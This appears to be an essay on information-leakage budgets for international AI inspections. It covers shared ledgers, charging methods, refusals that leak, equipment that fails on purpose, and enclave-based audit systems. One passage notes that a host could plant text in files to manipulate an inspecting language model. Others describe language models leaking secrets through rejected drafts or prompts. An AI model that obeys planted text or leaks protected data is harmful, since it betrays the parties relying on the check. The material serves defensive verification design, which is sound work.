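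If three agreements each allow 40 bits a year and their inspectors share results, the host could reveal 120 bits a year to the group. A rule against sharing would help only if the host could trust everyone to follow it, and the host could rarely detect a violation.

Giving all the inspectors the same verdict leaks the least information. Three copies of one monthly result reveal no more than one copy, so the host leaks at most 1.58 bits a month instead of 4.75. The inspectors would have to agree on the sample and the software, and each would lose the chance to pursue its own suspicions.

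If inspecting states want different checks, their agreements could draw on one shared leakage budget. However, a state friendly to the host could then sabotage inspections by using up the whole budget on useless questions before a rival had asked any. Fixed shares prevent this. For example, a 40-bit budget might give each of two inspectors 10 bits for its own checks and leave 20 for the joint monthly verdicts.

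An international body could also stand between the host and the member states. It would receive the detailed results and send the members one verdict a year, which could reveal at most one bit. Daley's example of an AI agreement includes a jointly governed secretariat that might fill this role. This arrangement reduces leakage to the members only if the body can keep the details confidential. If its staff report to their home governments, the budget should count whatever the body learns as known to those governments too.

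When one treaty replaces another, inspectors keep what they have learned, and many of the host's secrets stay the same. The new ten-year budget should therefore count the bits from earlier inspections as used, at least for models and keys that the host has not replaced.

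## Enforcing the budget during inspections

A 40-bit budget protects the host only if each check reveals no more than the number of bits the parties record for it, and nothing but the agreed verdict leaves the evaluation environment. Suppose the May check has failed under the model clause, and the inspector has used 11.6 bits of its reserve to find the first failing item. It now asks whether a different approved version of the model produced the recorded output. The answer can be yes, no or inconclusive, so the check uses 1.58 bits.

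### One check from request to release

The steps below take their hardware from Cankaya's working paper and add a shared ledger.

1. The inspector submits the program, the hashes of the records it will examine, a list of outcomes and a release time. It can't add an outcome or switch to other records later.
2. Both sides review the program and sign it. The environment runs only code with both signatures, so the inspector can't replace the program after the review.
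3. Both sides enter the charge in the ledger before the program runs. The charge is the same for every outcome, so nobody can dispute it after seeing the verdict.
4. Each party's computers run the program. In each set, a small, simple controller gives the inputs to a fast AI machine but withholds the output that the host claimed. A compromised machine therefore can't fake a match by copying the claim.
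5. The host compares the output of the inspector's computers with its own computation. Nothing leaves unless all the sets agree, so the inspector's computers can't slip other data into the verdict.
6. The host's gateway sends a message of fixed length at the release time, which leaves no room for a signal in the delay or the wording. An optical splitter, which duplicates a light signal, returns a copy to the inspector's computers. They can then confirm that the host forwarded the verdict unchanged.
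7. Both sides record the verdict beside the charge. If no message arrives, they record "inconclusive".

If the inspector had already asked whether the item fails again on a second run, the ledger for the reserve would read as follows.

| Entry | Outcomes | Charge | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | | | 20.0 bits |
| First failing item in May | 3,201 | 11.6 bits | 8.4 bits |
| Does the item fail again? | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6.8 bits |
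| Did another approved version produce the output? | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5.2 bits |

The cross-check in step 5 shows that the computers ran the same program correctly, but not that the program answers only the agreed question. If the reviewers miss a hidden trigger in step 2, all the computers will run it as written.

Review is especially hard when the program includes a language model, because nobody can predict its answers by reading its weights. Cankaya describes the Agentic Witnessing protocol, in which a language model reads private files and returns "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Four outcomes limit leakage to 2 bits per question, but reviewers can't tell what might make the model answer "unsure". The host could also plant text in the files to manipulate the model.

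The ledger has to cover everything the inspector receives, including messages sent before the verdict. *Answer-Only Disclosure* describes a leak in a common design for cloud language models, in which a small model on the user's computer reads a private document and drafts text for a cloud model to accept or reject. In 5 of 48 sessions, rejected drafts revealed the document's full secret code to the cloud, although the final answers never contained it. Progress reports and error logs could leak an inspection's secrets in the same way.

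The paper's design sends the cloud only the beginning of the answer that the user sees. To test this, the researchers recomputed the user's messages from the public input, the answer and the cloud's replies, and reproduced all 57,372 transcripts. A host could run a similar test by recomputing every outgoing message from the ledger and the verdicts. Any message it couldn't reproduce would be a possible leak. The paper's method doesn't cover timing, so an inspection would still need fixed release times.

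### Three ways to charge for a check

For each check, the model clause deducts the worst-case ceiling, which depends only on the number of possible outcomes. A pass/fail check therefore uses a full bit even when everyone expected a pass, and an inspector with a 20-bit budget gets 20 such checks even if they reveal almost nothing. The ceiling is too low if someone overlooks a possible outcome, such as a recognisable delay.

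A **certified bound** would let the inspector deduct fewer bits from the budget if someone proves that a particular check reveals less. This rarely helps with an error-free pass/fail check, whose min-capacity is exactly 1 bit unless it always gives the same verdict. A certificate is more useful if the program adds random errors or can't produce all of its listed outcomes. For example, a check with 18 listed outcomes uses 4.17 bits of the budget, but only 2.32 bits if a proof shows that just five can occur.

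Such proofs can be difficult. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, study the problem of deciding whether a program leaks at most a given amount. The claim that a program leaks nothing is easier to prove, because two secrets that produce different outputs would disprove it. Six runs with six different outputs would likewise disprove the claim that only five outputs are possible. But when leakage is measured as mutual information under a uniform prior, the paper shows that no fixed number of runs is enough to expose every violation of a limit.

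They also prove that deciding whether leakage stays within a limit is PP-hard, even for loop-free programs with only true/false variables. PP is a class of problems that ask whether more than half of all cases meet some condition, and no efficient method is known for the hardest of them. For example, suppose a pass/fail program examines 60 yes/no settings, with every combination equally likely. Certifying that its mutual information is at most 0.1 bits requires showing that fewer than 1.3% or more than 98.7% of about 10¹⁸ combinations pass. This may be obvious for a short program, but no known efficient method works for every program.

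*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) finds a similar gap for language models. It defines a leak as an output that a fixed test recognises as protected content. Anyone can confirm a leak by running the prompt that caused it, but no efficient general method is known for proving that no permitted prompt leaks. The proof becomes practical for some restricted models, such as those in which each part sees only a short stretch of text until a single final step combines the whole prompt. If two steps each combine the whole prompt, the problem can become hard again.

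The parties to an agreement could restrict their checks for the same reason. A program that adds up recorded computing time and compares the total with a limit is much easier to analyse than an arbitrary program from the inspector.

Testing is a poor substitute for proof. Feng and Stiller examined 30 cases in which a model leaked a planted secret for at least one of 4,096 prompts. An auditor who tested 256 of the prompts at random would find no leak in about 41% of these cases on average. Running prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the conclusion in 1 of 48 cases, so a certificate should specify how the program will run as well as its code. Until both sides accept a certificate, the ledger should charge the worst-case ceiling.

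The third method deducts the **estimated change in the inspector's belief** from the budget. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that tracks the belief of the person querying it as a probability distribution. Before answering a query, the system checks whether the answer could raise that person's knowledge above a threshold, and refuses if so. In an example from slides about the system, nobody may know a bank balance to the cent with more than 0.005% certainty. If all amounts are equally likely, at least 20,000 must remain possible, a range of $200.

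A threshold on belief protects yes/no facts better than a limit in bits does. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) gives the example of a rule that keeps a particular user's belief that a patient has cancer below 50%. The host could similarly limit the inspector's belief that the host trained on a competitor's outputs.

This method requires substantial computation, and its prior is open to dispute. Mardziel and colleagues simplify the computation by grouping possible secrets into geometric regions, in a way that never understates what someone has learned from the answers. In the 2013 journal version, they report that simpler shapes made their test cases run much faster with little or no loss of precision. But the method's guarantees assume that the system starts with the right prior.

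Suppose the inspector must never be more than 1% sure of the secret number, and the system assumes a uniform prior. It would allow the checks "at most 900", "at most 450", "at most 225" and "at most 112" in turn, because at least 100 candidates remain whatever the answers are. But if the inspector already knows from spies that the number is 100, 200, 400 or 800, the same checks will identify it, even though the system still counts at least 112 candidates.

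| | Worst-case ceiling | Certified bound | Estimated change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At most 900", uniform prior | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.19 bits for a pass, 3 bits for a fail |
| Pass/fail with 10% of verdicts flipped | 1 bit | 0.85 bits | Depends on the prior |
| 18 listed outcomes, 5 possible | 4.17 bits | 2.32 bits | Depends on the prior and the verdict |
| Main cost | Fewer checks | Expert analysis of each program | Agreement on a prior, and computation for every check |
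| Typical failure | An outcome nobody listed | A faulty proof or changed running conditions | An inspector who knows more than the system assumes |

A shared ledger also needs charges that both sides can calculate. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, each charge depends on the private document, so the user's computer keeps the ledger and stops drawing on the document when the budget runs out. Publishing the remaining balance could reveal something about the document. The worst-case ceiling avoids this problem, so it is the best default for a treaty. The host could still use belief tracking privately to decide how large a budget to accept, but not to decide which checks to refuse.

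### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose the secret number is 30, and the host refuses any check whose true answer would leave fewer than 100 candidates. The host tracks the candidates using only the answers it has given. An inspector who knows this rule can learn the number mostly from the host's refusals.

| Request | Response | Candidates by the host's count | What the inspector knows |
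|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50? | Refused | 1,024 | 1 to 50 |
| At most 25? | No | 999 | 26 to 50 |
| At most 37? | Refused | 999 | 26 to 37 |
| At most 31? | Refused | 999 | 26 to 31 |
| At most 28? | No | 996 | 29 to 31 |
| At most 30? | Refused | 996 | 29 or 30 |
| At most 29? | No | 995 | 30 |

The first refusal reveals that the number is at most 50, because the host would have answered "no" for any larger number. If refusals don't count against the budget, the ledger records 3 bits for the three answers, but the inspector has learned all 10 bits.

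Database researchers met this problem in trying to protect individual records while answering statistical queries. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which looks for breaches after the answers have gone out, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each new query. Only online auditing can prevent a breach, but its refusals can leak information.

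Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing in 2005 and published a journal version, *Denials leak information*, in 2014. The auditor decides whether to refuse a query using only that query and the earlier queries and answers. The person asking already has all of this and could predict the refusal, so the refusal tells them nothing new.

In the secret-number example, the host would refuse any check with a possible answer that leaves fewer than 100 candidates. A "yes" to "at most 50?" would leave 50, so the host refuses that check whatever the number is. It refuses the other six for the same reason, and the inspector learns nothing. This rule also blocks harmless checks. For 974 of the 1,024 numbers, the true answer to "at most 50?" would have been a safe "no".

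Refusals based on the ledger are simulatable if charges are fixed in advance, because both sides can see whether enough bits remain. Refusals based on a review of the program are riskier. If the host refuses to sign a program that checks for synthetic data, the inspector may conclude that the host used some. If refusals didn't count against the budget, the inspector could submit hundreds of programs and learn from which ones the host rejects.

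The host can reduce this risk by agreeing to written review criteria before inspections begin and by assigning the review to staff who have no access to the records. These staff should reply by a fixed deadline, because a long delay could reveal that a question is sensitive. If the host wants to keep the right to refuse for any reason, the parties should count refusal as another outcome and deduct every request from the information budget, including refused ones.

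### Equipment that fails on purpose

The inspector's computers in the evaluation environment handle the host's secrets, and someone could program them to fail when a secret has a certain property. Cankaya cites work by Yen and Joye on this kind of attack. A malicious device produces a wrong result, the cross-check blocks the release, and the missing verdict leaks one bit about the secret.

For example, the inspector's computers could fail in January if the model is a mixture of experts and in February if the host used synthetic data. The signed program would test for neither. If the host complies, twelve monthly checks could send 12 bits of the inspector's choosing, although twelve expected passes would normally reveal almost nothing. The model clause already counts these bits against the budget because it treats "inconclusive" as an outcome, but the attack lets the inspector use them to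 answer questions that the host never approved.

Cankaya's proposed fault rate would limit the attack, and the parties can count the transcripts that any fault allowance permits. For example, they could count them for twelve monthly checks, where they stop to investigate as soon as the faults exceed the allowance.

| Faults allowed per year | Possible transcripts | Most they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
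| 0 | 8,191 | 13.0 bits |
| 1 | 49,153 | 15.6 bits |
| 2 | 143,359 | 17.1 bits |
| 3 | 274,433 | 18.1 bits |
| No limit | 531,441 | 19.0 bits |

Most of these bits come from the pass/fail verdicts themselves. If the allowance is one fault, an inspector who wants to avoid an investigation can cause at most one. That fault can fall in any of the twelve months or not occur at all, which gives 13 possible signals, or 3.7 bits. Over three years, these signals would be enough to identify one configuration among 1,000.

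A percentage can make a large allowance look small. If the environment reported 10,000 checks separately and allowed 1% of them to fail, the pattern of faults alone could reveal 810 bits. Allowing two faults would reduce this to 37.3 bits.

A very strict allowance would instead trigger investigations of honest mistakes. If each monthly check has a 2% chance of an innocent fault, the parties would exceed an allowance of one failure a year in about 2% of years. They could make such failures rarer by letting the environment repeat a failed run up to twice before the fixed release time. If the faults are independent, all three runs would fail in about one in 125,000 checks, but repeats don't help with faults that recur on every run. The inspector should see only the final result, at the release time, because the number of repeats could also carry a signal.

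The rate of innocent faults is uncertain. Computers can round the same calculation differently depending on, for example, how many requests they process together. Cankaya proposes recording the details needed to reproduce the rounding exactly, and has demonstrated this for one model with 4 billion parameters. A reader commenting on the online version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objects that a single component with unpredictable results breaks exact reproduction. Any software update could also break it without anyone noticing. The parties should therefore measure the fault rate on non-sensitive work before setting an allowance.

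The host can see each fault, so repeated attacks are risky for an inspector who wants to stay undetected. But a fault doesn't show who caused it, and the host could also cause faults to hide a violation. To investigate, the parties could replace the equipment, then run the program on both the old and new equipment, using stand-in records with and without the properties suspected of triggering the fault. If the old equipment fails only on records with one of those properties, and the new equipment doesn't fail, the old equipment is probably the cause.

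### Signs that enforcement is failing

If routine checks produce nearly as many fails as passes, the inspector may be using them to extract information. When compliant items pass 99% of the time, each verdict reveals about 0.08 bits on average, but an inspector who halves the remaining candidates with each check learns a full bit each time. A compliant host has less than a two-in-a-million chance of failing 5 or more of 20 routine checks, if errors are independent. But the host could also be cheating, or the threshold could be wrong. The parties should therefore freeze the thresholds and investigate the failures with the same program.

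This sign is less useful for follow-up checks, whose answers are uncertain by design. It would also miss an inspector who lowers the limit by one each time and gets only passes until the last check. To catch this, the host should look for thresholds that keep changing, even if the verdicts look normal.

Another sign is **repeated checks**, which can average out random errors. If someone requests the same program on the same records, the environment should return the stored verdict without deducting from the budget. The ledger should deduct for any changed program as a new check, in case the inspector has only reworded the question.

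**Clustered faults** are the third sign. Suppose one model accounts for 10% of the checked records but 9 of 12 faults. If faults occurred at random, the chance of at least nine falling on that model would be about one in six million. The cause may be innocent, such as software that crashes on very large models, but the inspector can still learn from the pattern which model is unusual. The parties should suspend that program and test it on stand-ins before using it again.

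The host's response to faults can also leak information. If the host stops inspections only when faults match one of its secrets, it confirms to the inspector that the attack worked. Investigations should instead start automatically when a public count of faults exceeds an agreed limit. The findings also need an agreed format and should count against the budget in the ledger. For example, a report that the software crashed on models with more than a trillion parameters would reveal the size of the model.

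### What exists and what remains a proposal

Engineers have built several parts of such a system, mostly for other uses. Cankaya describes CIVET and TRIS, two warhead information barriers. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and releases only a go/no-go result. In TrustGuard, a small device checks an untrusted processor's work before any output leaves. Its developers tested the design in simulation and built a prototype of the device.

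Most recent systems for AI audits use enclaves, protected areas of a chip that isolate a program and its data from the rest of the computer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how participants can check an enclave before they send it anything. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs a report of the hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. Each participant then checks three things:

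- the signature
- whether the report includes a random number the participant supplied, which shows that it is new
- whether the hashes match the software the participant expects.

This could replace part of the review and signing procedure, because nobody has to rely on another participant's check.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The prototype runs agreed tests on a confidential model and publishes signed results that users can verify. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) presents a system that issues certificates about properties of confidential models and datasets. Lawfare reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations.

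Enclaves may suit a company and a regulator that both trust the chip's manufacturer. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments or even their own, and so proposes separate computers for each side. This evaluation environment and the network tap that would supply its hashes are still designs, although Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration tap in a few months. For the next stage, they cite Tlaie Boria (2026) on facilities where the host would repeat challenged computations under controls on what software runs and what data leaves.

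No published system appears to combine a shared ledger kept in bits, simulatable refusals, and verdicts cross-checked by rival states' computers. The ledger and refusal rules need only ordinary software, so a company and a regulator could test them on an existing enclave before anyone builds the hardware for a treaty.
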